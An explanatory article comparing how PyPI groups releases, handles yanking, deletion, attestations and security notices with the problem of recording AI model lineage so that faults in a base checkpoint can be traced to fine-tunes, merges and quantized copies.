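# Package-style release records for tracking which AI models derive from which base checkpoints, and where they fail

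## Packages, checkpoints and the questions a lineage record must answer

A package registry is a service that lists published software, with names, version numbers and other descriptive data, and lets people download it. The standard registry for the programming language Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI), which keeps the releases of a package together under one entry. AI models have their own registries. The best known is Hugging Face, which hosts over three million models. Many of them are existing models that somebody downloaded, changed and uploaded again. A lineage record is a statement of which models an artifact (a published file or set of files) came from, and how. If a registry kept related models together in a similar way to PyPI, a person who found a fault in one model could look up the others that descend from it.

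### What a package registry holds

PyPI organizes software into projects, such as a library for drawing charts, each with a unique name. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines a release as a snapshot of a project, identified by a version number. One release can hold several files. Version 1.0 of the chart library might come as source code and as a set of wheels, which are ready-built files whose names include the Python version and platform they fit. When a user asks for version 1.0, the installer picks the file that suits their machine. If the maintainer later finds that 1.0 is broken, they can yank it. Installers then skip its files by default, but anyone who asks for that exact version can still get them.

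Packages can also depend on each other. A weather program may need the chart library, so its author lists the library as a requirement, such as version 1.3 or newer. The chart library remains separate on the user's disk. When its maintainer fixes a fault, the user installs the new release and the weather program uses the fixed version without its author having to change anything.

### Weights, checkpoints and five ways of reusing them

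Most of what matters in an AI model is in its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers using examples. A large model has billions of weights. No programmer wrote them, and nobody can read them like source code to see what the model will do.

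A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights. Developers save checkpoints at intervals during training, so a single training run can produce dozens, and a lab may publish more than one. When someone uses a checkpoint as the starting point for a new model, the checkpoint is called the base model, or parent, and the new model is called a derived model. Making a derived model requires access to the base model's weights, which anyone may download if the base model is open-weight.

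The most common way to derive a model is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. For example, a law firm might train a general model on ten years of its own contracts. The result, called a fine-tune, usually has the same number of weights as its parent, and most of them differ only slightly from the parent's.

An adapter gets a similar effect without changing the parent. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small number of extra ones, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains. The adapter file is small and easy to share, but it does nothing without the base model, so it comes with a settings file that names that model. Hugging Face's loading software reads the name from there.

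Quantization rounds a model's weights to a lower numerical precision to save memory. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts a model to about a quarter of its size, according to Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts*. A model with seven billion weights shrinks from about 28 gigabytes to 7, which can make it small enough to run on a laptop.

Merging computes a new model from the weights of two or more existing ones. The simplest method averages their corresponding weights and needs no further training. The new model derives from all of the originals, but nobody can recover them from it alone.

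In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" but receives none of its weights. A distilled model is therefore not a derived model in the sense used for the other four methods, however much the teacher has shaped it.

Reusing a model through these methods differs from the weather program's use of the chart library. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* that a software developer typically imports a library passively, pinned to a version, whereas reusing a model usually means actively creating a new artifact that carries its parent's weights and behaviour. The child's file contains an altered copy of the parent's weights, so repairing the parent afterwards does not fix the child. Adapters come closest to the package case because they load the base model afresh each time, but a repaired base may not suit an adapter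 trained against the old one.

### Succession and derivation

The word "version" covers two relations that a lineage record must distinguish. In succession, a maintainer replaces their own 1.0 with 1.1 and expects users to upgrade. In derivation, someone makes a new artifact from an existing one, typically someone else's, and the original stays in use. The law firm's fine-tune does not replace the general model, and the lab that trained the general model may never learn that the fine-tune exists.

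Hugging Face records derivation and replacement in separate fields of the model card, a model's description page, which is partly machine-readable. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can name the model they started from, the declared parent, in the "base_model" field and link to a replacement in the "new_version" field. In the documentation's own examples, one model appears in both relations. The card for layla-v3 links to layla-v4 as its new version, and a merge lists layla-v4 as one of its two parents, alongside a model by a different developer. A reader who took both links to mean "later version of" would conclude that the merge had superseded layla-v4, which nobody has said.

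*PROV-DM* (2013), the general standard for records of origin from the web standards body W3C, separates succession from derivation less cleanly. It treats a revision as a kind of derivation in which the new version contains substantial content from the original. That suits documents and most software, but it fits models badly because a lab can train its 2.0 from scratch, with a new design and new data, without reusing any weights from 1.0. The two models then share a name and a maintainer but nothing else that matters for tracing a fault. A lab can also fine-tune its own 1.0 and call the result 1.1, which is both a successor and a derivative. Anyone who traced a fault in 1.0 by following the version numbers would raise a needless alarm about the from-scratch 2.0 and miss every fine-tune made outside the lab.

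### Four questions

Any record of a model's origins can be judged by how well it answers four questions:

1. Which exact artifact is this?
2. What did its maker start from, and what did they do to it?
3. What else comes from the same parent?
4. Who made the change?

Identifying exactly which model a record refers to is often difficult. W3C gives the example of two people citing one article: Alice cites the text as it stood on a certain date, because she may edit it later, while Bob cites the article in general. A card that names only "A's model" as the parent is like Bob's citation. If the lab has since replaced the file, or published three checkpoints under similar names, readers can't tell which one the card means. The usual remedy is a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. Two people whose files have the same hash can be confident that they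 have the same model, whatever its name. A hash doesn't show ancestry, though, because a fine-tune's hash bears no resemblance to its parent's.

To show what the maker started from, the record needs to name the parent models and the operation that produced the child. With only a bare link between two models, a reader can't tell whether the child is a rounded copy or the product of months of retraining, and those cases warrant quite different suspicions if the parent turns out to be faulty. Using a model also isn't enough to make it a parent. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a developer may download a model, try it out, and then train from another. W3C deliberately leaves open what makes a derivation real. Its standard provides a way to state that one thing came from another, but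 the truth of that statement has to be settled elsewhere. For models, one way to do so is with a fingerprint, a measurement of a model's weights or outputs that helps test whether it derives from another.

Finding the other children of a parent requires searching every model's record for that parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws these relationships as family trees, with a dot for each model and an arrow from each parent to each child. In the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, some of the base model's children are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized copies, and two of the fine-tunes have descendants of their own. Finding siblings is the most demanding of the four questions because it depends on every uploader recording their model's parent, while one honest uploader is enough to establish where a single model came from.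 A model whose maker left the field blank is missing from the tree.

An account name helps identify who made a change, but it may belong to a person, a company or nobody identifiable. Responsibility can also be shared. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department, where both bear some responsibility. The same applies to an engineer who uploads a fine-tune for an employer. The person who wrote the record may not be the one who did the work, so W3C lets a set of origin statements have a recorded origin of its own. An attestation, which is a signed statement about how or by whom a file was made, is a stronger tool. The signature ties the statement to whoever holds the signing key, but doesn't guarantee that the statement is true.

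### A fault in A's checkpoint

An invented case shows how the questions are related. Lab A publishes a base model. B, a small company, fine-tunes it for customer service. C, a hobbyist, merges B's model with one by D, without checking what D's model was derived from. E, a software firm, quantizes C's merge and deploys it in a product. Some months later, a researcher finds that A's checkpoint writes code with a security hole when a certain phrase appears in the request.

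Suppose a weight is 0.210 in A's checkpoint and B's training moves it to 0.204. C averages it with the corresponding weight in D's model, 0.390, to get 0.297, which E rounds to 0.30. Billions of other weights change in the same way. E's file shares no hash with anything A published, so E cannot identify A by comparing files byte for byte. Unless somebody runs a fingerprint test, tracing the file to A depends on three written links: from E's file to C's merge, from the merge to B's fine-tune, and from the fine-tune to A's checkpoint. If each maker names the parent correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all three links are correct about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

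Tracing the behaviour is harder from A's end. A has had no dealings with C or E, and would have to search for every model whose record lists A's checkpoint as a parent, then for every model derived from one of those, and so on. A would then have to run each model to find out whether it has the behaviour, because B's training or C's averaging may have weakened or removed it. If D also started from A's checkpoint, D's model belongs on the list too, and the behaviour could have reached E by two routes.

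The most urgent use for that list is recall. A publisher can't call in copies of a model and repair them as a car maker can with vehicles, so recall means warning people and hoping that they stop, test or retrain. If A publishes a corrected 1.1, that won't change E's product. Deleting the faulty checkpoint from the registry doesn't stop the fine-tunes from running either, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can break adapters that depend on the missing weights.

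Licences raise a slower version of the same problem. Suppose A's licence forbids use in medical advice and B's card repeats the condition, but C overlooks it and releases the merge under terms that permit any use. E sees no restriction on C's page and sells the product to clinics. Laufer and colleagues note that derived models sometimes carry licences whose terms differ from their parents'. E must also consider D's terms, which may conflict with A's. E cannot check any of this without knowing that A and D are in the lineage.

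An investigator may also need to establish who is responsible for the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "downstream developer" for anyone who builds models, systems or services on existing ones. The term covers B, C and E, so it does little to settle which of them is responsible, and some laws attach duties specifically to those who modify a model. B may have trained away a safeguard that A had put in. C may then have restored the safeguard, or removed it for good, by averaging in D's weights. To find out, an investigator needs the exact file that each of them started from and the exact file that each published. If B has deleted the fine-tune and nobody kept a copy, the investigator can still compare A's checkpoint with E's product, but will have trouble telling which changes were B's.

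## How PyPI keeps releases, metadata and platform builds in one entry

A PyPI entry has three levels: a project, its releases, and the files in each release. PyPI's *JSON API* documents one of the two interfaces programs use to read these entries and gives a full example for a small demonstration package called sampleproject.

### The sampleproject entry

The example lists seven releases, from 1.0 to 4.0.0. Release 4.0.0 has two files, uploaded one second apart on 6 November 2024. They are a source archive, `sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz`, which holds the code and whatever a machine needs to build it, and a wheel, `sampleproject-4.0.0-py3-none-any.whl`. Release 1.2.0, from 2015, also has a source archive and a wheel.

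Release 1.0 is still listed, but it has no files, and the entry includes no reason for this. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*, the general specification for package indexes, permits this. Someone who finds sampleproject 1.0 in an old list of requirements can confirm that PyPI has a record of that version number, but can't find out when it appeared or check an old copy against it, because upload times and hashes are recorded only for files.

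Each file has its own record, with its name, size, download address, upload time and three hashes from different algorithms. The wheel and the source archive share version number 4.0.0 but have different SHA-256 hashes, starting with c23e447e and 0ace7980 respectively, so a hash identifies a single file. The record also has a yanked flag and a field for the reason. In the index specification's example, the source archive of holygrail 1.0 is flagged as yanked with the reason "Had a vulnerability", but the wheel is not flagged.

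Other fields describe the release as a whole. Version 4.0.0 requires Python 3.9 or later and one other package, peppercorn. Two more packages, check-manifest and coverage, are needed only if the user asks for the optional development or testing features. The package requirements name projects and contain no hashes. A requirement can specify a range of versions, but the one for peppercorn doesn't, so any release of it will do.

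PyPI takes the description of a release from the first file a maintainer uploads and doesn't update it when more files follow, so it may not match what is in the files. If a maintainer uploads a source archive that states the wrong licence, then corrects the wheel before uploading it, the release will still show the wrong licence. The wheel's own metadata will be right, and an index can serve it separately, so a careful reader can check both.

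The entry's author and maintainer fields are free text, and in the example they read "A. Random Developer" and "A. Great Maintainer". The ownership field lists the accounts that run the project as a whole: theacodes as owner, pypa-bot as maintainer, and the organization pypa. No field gives the account that uploaded a particular file, so an investigator could learn from this entry who runs the project today, but not who published 1.2.0 in 2015.

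Some fields are no longer useful. PyPI sets "has_sig", whose name refers to whether a file has a signature, to false for every file and advises against using it. PyPI also recommends that programs get the list of releases from its simple API, the interface installers use, which puts the files of all releases in one flat list and the versions in another. A file's record can also link to evidence of where the file came from.

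### From file name to installed package

An installer chooses among the files of a release largely by their names. The sampleproject wheel makes few demands: "py3-none-any" means any Python 3, no particular binary interface and any platform. Packages with compiled parts have to be more specific. One wheel of NumPy, a library for numerical computing, has the name `numpy-2.3.2-cp313-cp313t-musllinux_1_2_x86_64.whl`. Under the rules in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Binary distribution format*, the name splits at the hyphens:

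| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `numpy` | The project |
| `2.3.2` | The version |
| `cp313` | Python tag: version 3.13 of CPython, the standard implementation of Python |
| `cp313t` | ABI tag: compiled for the "free-threaded" build of CPython 3.13, which can run several threads of Python code at once |
| `musllinux_1_2_x86_64` | Platform tag: Linux with version 1.2 or later of the musl system library, on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor |

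ABI stands for application binary interface, the conventions by which compiled code and the interpreter exchange data. Musl, which Alpine Linux uses, is one of two common versions of the C library that Linux programs rely on. Most other Linux systems use glibc and need a file with a "manylinux" tag instead.

When someone on Alpine Linux asks for NumPy, the installer fetches the project's file list and picks a version, normally the newest that meets the user's requirements. It skips files meant for other versions of Python, then compares the tags of the remaining wheels with the tag combinations the machine accepts, listed in order of preference. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Platform compatibility tags* gives 14 such combinations for CPython 3.3 on 64-bit Linux, starting with code compiled for exactly that interpreter and system and ending with plain Python written for version 3.0.

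When more than one wheel would work, the installer takes the one whose tags come earliest in the list. For example, if a maintainer publishes two wheels under the same version, one with an optional compiled extension and one without, the installer takes the compiled one. As it unpacks the wheel, it checks each file against the wheel's own list of hashes and stops if one doesn't match. If no wheel suits the machine, the installer can try to build the package from the source archive.

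A user who asks for NumPy doesn't see the separate platform builds. They get version 2.3.2, and so does a colleague on Windows, even though the colleague's installer downloads a different file. Either of them can report a bug in "NumPy 2.3.2", and the maintainers will know which code to look at.

### Builds for different graphics cards

The tags can't describe which GPU software a build needs, though GPUs are the processors that run most machine-learning software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, needs separate builds for different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and for ROCm, AMD's counterpart. A platform tag covers only the operating system, the processor family and the core system libraries. Two PyTorch builds for the same Python version and Linux platform but different CUDA versions would therefore have identical file names, so a release couldn't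 hold both.

Maintainers work around this in several ways, most of which split up the entry. *PEP 817*, a Python Enhancement Proposal (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2025), describes the main ones. PyTorch runs a separate index for each type of hardware, and users have to find the right address. CuPy, a numerical library for GPUs, has registered 55 package names, such as cupy-cuda12x and cupy-rocm-5-0, and has never used most of them. XGBoost publishes its CPU-only version as a separate project, xgboost-cpu. Packages split this way often install overlapping files, so if a user ends up with two of them, one can overwrite parts of the other.

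In December 2025, 552 of 8,136 reports in the issue tracker of uv, a Python installer, contained the word "torch", which is a crude sign of the confusion. The extra names also help impostors, since a user accustomed to them might trust a malicious package called numpy-cuda. Faults are harder to trace because a single release has several entries. A notice about cupy doesn't cover cupy-cuda12x unless its writer lists both.

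*PEP 825* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such builds back under one version by adding a label to the end of each wheel's filename. In its example, PyTorch 2.13.0 has wheels labelled cuda12.6, cuda13.0, cuda13.2, rocm7.2 and null. The maintainer picks each label, and a small file inside the wheel defines it with entries such as `nvidia :: cuda_version_lower_bound :: 12.8`. The index also publishes a file combining these definitions for the release, so an installer can compare the wheels without opening each one.

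The installer would discard the builds that the machine can't run and rank the others. On a machine with a suitable Nvidia card, the builds for CUDA 13 would rank above the one for CUDA 12. The null build, which requires only the ordinary tags, would rank last among the labelled wheels. Most existing installers would treat a labelled wheel's longer file name as invalid and skip the wheel, so a maintainer could put labelled and unlabelled wheels in the same release.

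None of this is in use yet. Paul Moore, who was responsible for deciding on *PEP 825*, accepted it provisionally in 2026. Under the acceptance notice, the format may still change if later proposals in the series require it, and the acceptance becomes final only when the whole series has passed. The other three proposals were still in preparation in October 2026, according to Dekhtiar and colleagues. One covers how an installer detects a machine's GPU, and the labels are of little use without that detection.

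When a release contains several builds, PEP 825 requires their metadata to agree. A label must stand for the same properties in every wheel. If "cuda13.0" covers certain graphics cards in the wheel for Python 3.13, it must cover the same ones in the wheel for Python 3.14. The wheels must also rank types of hardware compatibly. One wheel's ranking may be longer than another's, but only by adding entries at the end. Otherwise two installers could both follow the rules and pick different builds. The publisher must ensure this consistency, and installers may assume it without checking.

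The rule doesn't cover the packages that each build requires. A CUDA build of PyTorch needs libraries that a CPU build does not. The proposal recommends that every wheel contain the same list of requirements, with conditions that apply some of them only to certain builds, but a publisher may still give each wheel a different list. The *Appendix* to PEP 825 reports that a superficial search in 2024 found 32 packages whose wheels already differed meaningfully in this way, so there may be more.

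Even a few releases whose wheels have different requirements can cause trouble, because uv and Poetry read the requirements of one wheel and apply them to the whole release. This has repeatedly caused problems for Poetry users who install open3d, a package whose requirements vary by platform. The specification doesn't support this shortcut, since it allows wheels in the same release to differ, but the shortcut saves time and nearly always works because most maintainers choose to keep their wheels' requirements the same.

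### How a notice reaches the affected versions

A shared version number is most useful when a release turns out to have a problem. In February 2021, Django's developers announced that a malicious archive could make one of the website framework's functions write files outside the intended folder. They rated the flaw low severity and issued three corrected releases, 3.1.6, 3.0.12 and 2.2.18, one for each version series they then supported.

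The public notice of the flaw has the identifier PYSEC-2021-9. A copy held by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL's *PYSEC-2021-9* (2021), gives three pairs of versions in which the flaw was introduced and then fixed: 2.2 and 2.2.18, 3.0 and 3.0.12, and 3.1 and 3.1.6. It then lists each affected version. A single cut-off wouldn't have worked, because 3.0.5 is higher than 2.2.18 and still has the flaw.

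PyPI attaches vulnerability notices to the entry. A query for a particular release of Django returns any known vulnerabilities, each with a "fixed_in" list of the versions that correct it. An administrator who finds Django 3.0.5 on a server can look up that version and upgrade to 3.0.12 without leaving the 3.0 series. The query must specify 3.0.5, because a query for the project as a whole returns only the latest release's vulnerabilities. If a notice is retracted as mistaken, its "withdrawn" field gives the time of the retraction, so that programs can clear the alert.

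All this relies on a version number referring to the same code for everyone. Wheels may also have a build number, which a maintainer can use when rebuilding a version with different tools. The Python Packaging User Guide warns against using it for changes that a security notice may have to mention, and tells maintainers to issue a new version instead, because the build number isn't part of the version and is hard to refer to externally. A lab that replaced a model's weights without changing its version number would create the same problem, because a notice about "version 1.0" would cover both the faulty file and the repaired one.

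Deciding which versions a notice should list takes some guesswork. Many Python notices start as entries in a general catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which may not use PyPI's names. According to the README of *advisory db*, the collection that holds the PYSEC notices, a program uses rules of thumb to match these entries to exact packages and versions, and people check a small share of the results. The listed range may also depend on which versions the developers chose to examine. Django's announcement covers only the versions that the project still supported, so releases older than 2.2, where the range starts, could have the same flaw.

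Copies of a package that someone else distributes need their own security notices. Bitnami, which repackages open-source software for easy deployment, has a Django package under its own name. Its notice for the same flaw is *BIT-django-2021-3281* (2024) in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities from which PyPI also draws its notices. The notice is dated March 2024, three years after the original, though that may only be when it entered the database. OSV's main record, *PYSEC-2021-9* (2021), lists Bitnami's notice as another name for the same problem. A distributor can also use OSV's "upstream" field to link its notice to the one it responds to.

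A recall of AI models could borrow much of this. In the earlier example of a security hole in lab A's checkpoint, A could publish a notice that lists the affected releases and the first one without the fault. Anyone running A's own files would know what to do. B's fine-tune has a different name and its own version numbers, so it would match nothing in A's notice. B would have to test the fine-tune and publish a second notice with A's in the upstream field, and C and E would have to do the same for the merge and the product. Most derived models would need this chain of notices, whereas packages need it mainly for repackaged or copied code, because a scanner can find an ordinary dependency by its own version number.

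### Builds of one source

The files of a release are supposed to be builds of one source. According to the Python Packaging User Guide, the general metadata should apply to the whole release rather than to a single build. The guide's *Core metadata specifications* makes part of this a rule. When someone builds a wheel from a source archive, each metadata field in the wheel must match the archive, unless the author has marked that field as "Dynamic", which lets the build process fill it in. In the sampleproject entry, the list of required packages is marked "Dynamic".

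The rule applies only to building a wheel, so someone who downloads a finished wheel can't be sure that its metadata matches the source archive beside it. Maintainers often run Linux wheels through a tool called auditwheel, which modifies a wheel after the build and may change its metadata. The version number and neighbouring file names suggest a common source, but readers have to trust the maintainer that the wheel came from that code.

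PyPI's metadata also has no field for "derived from". Two rarely used fields come close. Provides-Dist lists other projects that a package contains, as source archives of the database ZODB used to contain a project called transaction. Obsoletes-Dist lists projects that a package replaces, for example after a change of name. Popular installers ignore both fields, so publishers have little reason to fill them in. Someone who copies Django's code, alters it and uploads the result under a new name doesn't have to record the connection with Django in either field. PyPI is good at keeping a project's builds and versions together, but it doesn't group the project's descendants.

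Quantized copies are the derived models that most resemble the builds of a package. The maker produces them from one set of weights, usually without further training, and offers several sizes to suit different machines. If a lab published its checkpoint at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, one release with three labelled files would describe them quite well, and a program could pick the largest file that fits in the user's memory. A fine-tune wouldn't belong in that release, because its maker meant to change what the model does.

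Platform builds of a package are only partly like quantized copies of a model. NumPy should behave the same whether it is compiled for Windows or Linux, and its maintainers would treat clearly different answers as a bug, though tiny differences do occur, for instance when builds use different mathematical libraries. Someone who quantizes a model accepts some change in its answers to get a smaller file. One check of the source code is therefore enough for a notice about Django 3.0.5 to cover every file in the release, but a notice about A's 16-bit checkpoint can't safely cover the 4-bit copy unless somebody tests that copy separately. On model registries that copy is often in another person's repository, whereas only accounts with rights to a PyPI project can add a wheel to its releases.

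## What PyPI's history guarantees and what it leaves out

Files can disappear from PyPI, but nobody can replace one with different contents under the same name. For example, anyone who requests `sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz` next year will get either the file that is there today or no file.

Until January 2015, a maintainer could delete a file from PyPI and upload another with the same name. This made it easy to fix a mistake soon after a release, but two people who both installed version 1.0 could end up with different code. Donald Stufft (2015) announced in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole* that PyPI would refuse any previously used file name. A maintainer who finds a mistake in 1.0 now has to issue a new version. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, the ban still applies after someone deletes and recreates the project.

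### Yanking and deletion

A project's owners can delete a file, a release or the whole project at any time. Other maintainers can upload files but not delete them. *PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) proposed yanking as an alternative to deletion because maintainers had no good way to handle a broken release. New users would install it if it stayed up, but deleting it would break systems that required that exact version and might never have run into the fault.

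| | Yanking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to on PyPI | A whole release | A file, a release or a project |
| Ordinary installs | Installers normally skip the release | Installers can't find it |
| Installs that ask for that exact version | Still work | Fail |
| Project's storage allowance | Frees no space | Frees space |
| Reversal | Possible at any time | PyPI treats deletion as permanent |

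The general standard lets an index yank single files, but PyPI supports yanking only whole releases, according to its *Yanking* documentation. If the maintainer gives a reason, PyPI shows it on the release page.

Deleting a project also frees its name. Suppose the owner of the chart library deletes it and a stranger registers the name. The stranger can't reuse the old file names, but can publish a version 1.9, and any program that requires "1.3 or newer" will install it. The stranger could also add a wheel for version 1.3 if the original 1.3 had only a source archive. Before owners delete a project, PyPI warns them that new releases could appear under the old name, according to a notice a user copied into the forum thread *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*. Some registries never release a name, which *Crafting a Package Deletion Policy* (Denbraver, 2025) calls best practice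 for security.

### The attempt to limit deletion

*PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed that owners could delete a file only within 72 hours of uploading it. After that, they could only yank it. Test versions, such as betas, would be exempt, and PyPI's administrators could still delete anything, for example malware.

Several accidents prompted the proposal. In July 2022, the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to remove the "critical" label PyPI had given it, without realizing that this would also delete every old release. The deletion broke pytest, a widely used testing tool, among others. According to the forum thread *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?*, an administrator took about an hour to restore the 35 files by hand. PyPI's help page now rules out such restorations "without exception", although its page on storage limits still mentions help from administrators.

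Codecov, a tool for measuring how much of a program its tests cover, disappeared from PyPI in April 2023. Its maintainers had announced long before that they would retire it, but many users ran it in automated systems and never saw the warnings. The maintainers recreated the project with one new release. PyPI doesn't allow deleted files to be uploaded again, so they couldn't restore the old files themselves, and every system pinned to an old version stayed broken.

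Deletion can also destroy evidence. In June 2023, the maintainer of python-sonarqube-api removed all releases before 2.0.2, then rewrote the version history in the source repository, which made it harder for users to compare releases. Woodruff and Challande point out that an outside investigator may be unable to tell a maintainer's tidying from an attacker's attempt to hide malware. An investigator who needs a deleted base model may likewise be unable to tell why it was removed.

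Nine of the 13 registries that Woodruff and Challande compared already had tighter rules that restricted deletion by users. One was npm, the JavaScript registry, which changed its policy after a maintainer deleted a package called left-pad in 2016. The package was about a dozen lines long, but thousands of projects used it, and many of them stopped building.

Maintainers had practical reasons to keep the ability to delete files, mainly PyPI's storage limits. By default, PyPI allows 100 MiB per file and 10 GiB per project. A project with large wheels can run out of space just as it needs to publish a fix. It can request a higher limit, but administrators may respond slowly or refuse. Deleting old files frees space immediately, while yanking them frees none. In the forum discussion of *PEP 763*, one participant argued that users can protect themselves against a package disappearing, but can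 do nothing about a release that its maintainers were unable to publish. That's a fair point about a single urgent release, but most known cases of widespread damage come from deletions.

The allowance counts only the files PyPI lists. Someone who helps run PyPI says in *Removing quota limits on PyPI* that deleted files are rarely removed from long-term storage, and that the total had roughly doubled in two years to about 24 terabytes. Anyone who has a deleted file's direct address may still be able to download it. Maintainers sometimes delete a file because it contains a password, but this doesn't reliably make the password inaccessible.

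The only source archive PyTorch's maintainers had left on PyPI was a very old version, 0.1.2. Installers picked it on systems without a suitable wheel, such as 32-bit Windows. Yanking it didn't help, because the standard lets an installer fall back on a yanked file when nothing else fits, and bug reports kept coming. One maintainer wrote in *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?* that they could have published a dummy archive that stopped with an error message, but deletion seemed better.

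Stufft, who had to decide on the proposal, favoured limits on deletion in principle but wrote in the discussion of *PEP 763* that he couldn't imagine accepting them until projects had another way to manage their storage. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 on the grounds that PyPI's deletion policy didn't necessarily belong in a formal Python proposal. Owners can therefore still delete releases of any age.

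### New files in old releases

The ban on reusing file names did not stop an attacker from adding a file with a new name to an old release. Suppose version 2.1 of a package came out three years ago with a single wheel for any platform. An attacker with the project's stolen credentials could upload a malicious wheel for 2.1, tagged for Python 3.13 on Linux. Installers prefer the more specific wheel, so people who had pinned version 2.1 for safety would get the malicious one unless they had also recorded the original file's hash.

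PyPI closed this gap on 8 July 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used the method, according to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*. Developers had discussed such a limit in January 2024, but some projects relied on late uploads to support new versions of Python. NumPy 2.3.2, for instance, might work on a Python version released months later and need only another wheel.

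The idea came back in March 2026, after attackers compromised two popular packages, Telnyx and LiteLLM (a library for calling language models). PyPI's staff then checked how much disruption a limit would cause. They found that only 56 of the top 15,000 packages, fewer than 0.4%, had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The check covered only one Python version, but it looked at the same practice that had stalled the earlier discussion. Developers at a packaging meeting in 2026 broadly agreed that projects could issue a new version instead of adding wheels late.

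The new limit wouldn't have stopped the March attacks, because the attackers published new releases. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs didn't pin a version and so fetched the latest one. Users who asked for an older version kept getting the older files.

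Both projects ran Trivy, a security scanner, in their automated release process, and referred to it by a label that could later point to different code. The attackers exploited this to steal the credentials for publishing on PyPI. A project can have a stable history on PyPI and still depend on code hosted elsewhere that changes under the same name.

PyPI advises users not to rely on the 14-day limit yet. It has no official "closed" status for a release, so a program can't check whether more files may still be added. A later standard, PEP 694, is meant to define that status.

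### Descriptions and attestations

A release's description can be inaccurate even though its contents are fixed, because PyPI stores whatever metadata the uploader supplies. The Python Packaging User Guide requires only the metadata format's version, the package's name and its version number. The author, the licence and the link to the source code are optional. Someone could upload a package that links to Django's repository but uses none of Django's code.

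An attestation provides better evidence of where a file came from. Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram (2024), in *PEP 740*, set out the format, which PyPI uses together with Trusted Publishing, an arrangement in which a project authorizes a particular automated workflow to upload its files. For a project hosted on GitHub, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. GitHub gives the running workflow a short-lived token that identifies the workflow and its repository.
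2. Sigstore, a public signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a temporary signing key.
3. The workflow uses the key to sign a statement containing the file's name and SHA-256 hash.
4. PyPI checks the attestation when the file arrives and rejects the upload if the check fails.

Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, so a project can look for signatures it didn't make. Because the signing key is temporary, maintainers don't have to guard a permanent one. PyPI used to accept signatures made with maintainers' own keys, but stopped in May 2023 after an investigation found that most of those signatures couldn't be matched to a public key or otherwise usefully checked.

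Attestations provide some information about who published a file, which the ordinary entry does not. They identify a repository and a workflow, but not necessarily the person who started the workflow. They are optional, so many files have none.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the example of `sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz`, which has an attestation from the repository pypa/sampleproject. The attestation proves that the file came from that repository and hasn't changed since, but not that the code is safe or that the people who run the repository are honest. If the next release came from "pypa/evil-sampleproject", or had no attestation, a user could notice the change and investigate. But an attacker who slipped malicious code into the usual repository would get a valid attestation for it, and a signature on a model's weights has the same limit.

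Comparing a release with earlier ones works only if the earlier ones have attestations. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted Trusted Publishing after the attacks, so in March their users had no established publishing identity to check the malicious releases against.

### Forks and copied code

Suppose version 1.3 of the chart library has a flaw in the function that reads data files, and version 1.4 fixes it. Three other projects on PyPI have the same flaw:

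- The weather program lists the chart library as a requirement and runs with version 1.3.
- Quickcharts is a fork, a separately developed copy. Its maker took the code of 1.3, made the drawing faster and uploaded the result under the new name.
- A school timetable program contains only the faulty function, which its author copied and pasted.

PyPI's record links version 1.3 to its successor, 1.4, and the weather program to the chart library. It doesn't link quickcharts or the timetable program to the chart library unless their authors choose to mention it. Without that mention, a notice about the chart library wouldn't reach either project.

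Quickcharts breaks none of the rules. Its file names are new, its files can't change, and it can have a valid attestation, which would correctly identify the forker's repository. PyPI rejects a file whose contents exactly match one it already has, but quickcharts' files differ because their metadata contains the new project name.

Forks are a normal part of PyPI. *PEP 541*, the Python Enhancement Proposal that governs package names, requires anyone who wants to take over an abandoned name to show why a fork under another name wouldn't be enough. This steers people towards forks, even though the metadata has no "derived from" field. The Obsoletes-Dist field would be a poor substitute, since the maker of a hostile fork could use it to declare the original obsolete.

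PyPI's record of dependencies has gaps. Woodruff and Challande note that some source archives compute their requirements during the build, so PyPI can't record them without running untrusted code. This is one reason they didn't adopt npm's practice of blocking the deletion of packages that others depend on.

Wheels can also contain other people's software that the metadata doesn't mention. In *PEP 770*, Seth Larson (2025) gives the example of Pillow, an image-processing package whose wheel included 16 compiled libraries. Common scanning tools detected none of them. If one of those libraries had a security hole, an administrator who relied on those tools wouldn't know that the server was affected. The security company Endor Labs named such components "phantom dependencies" in 2023, according to a white paper by Larson (2025).

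*PEP 770* lets a package include a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components inside it. The common formats can also describe where software came from, so the maker of quickcharts could name the chart library there. PyPI doesn't require such a list or check that it is complete. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that over 300 projects included one later in 2025. By comparison, PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects every day.

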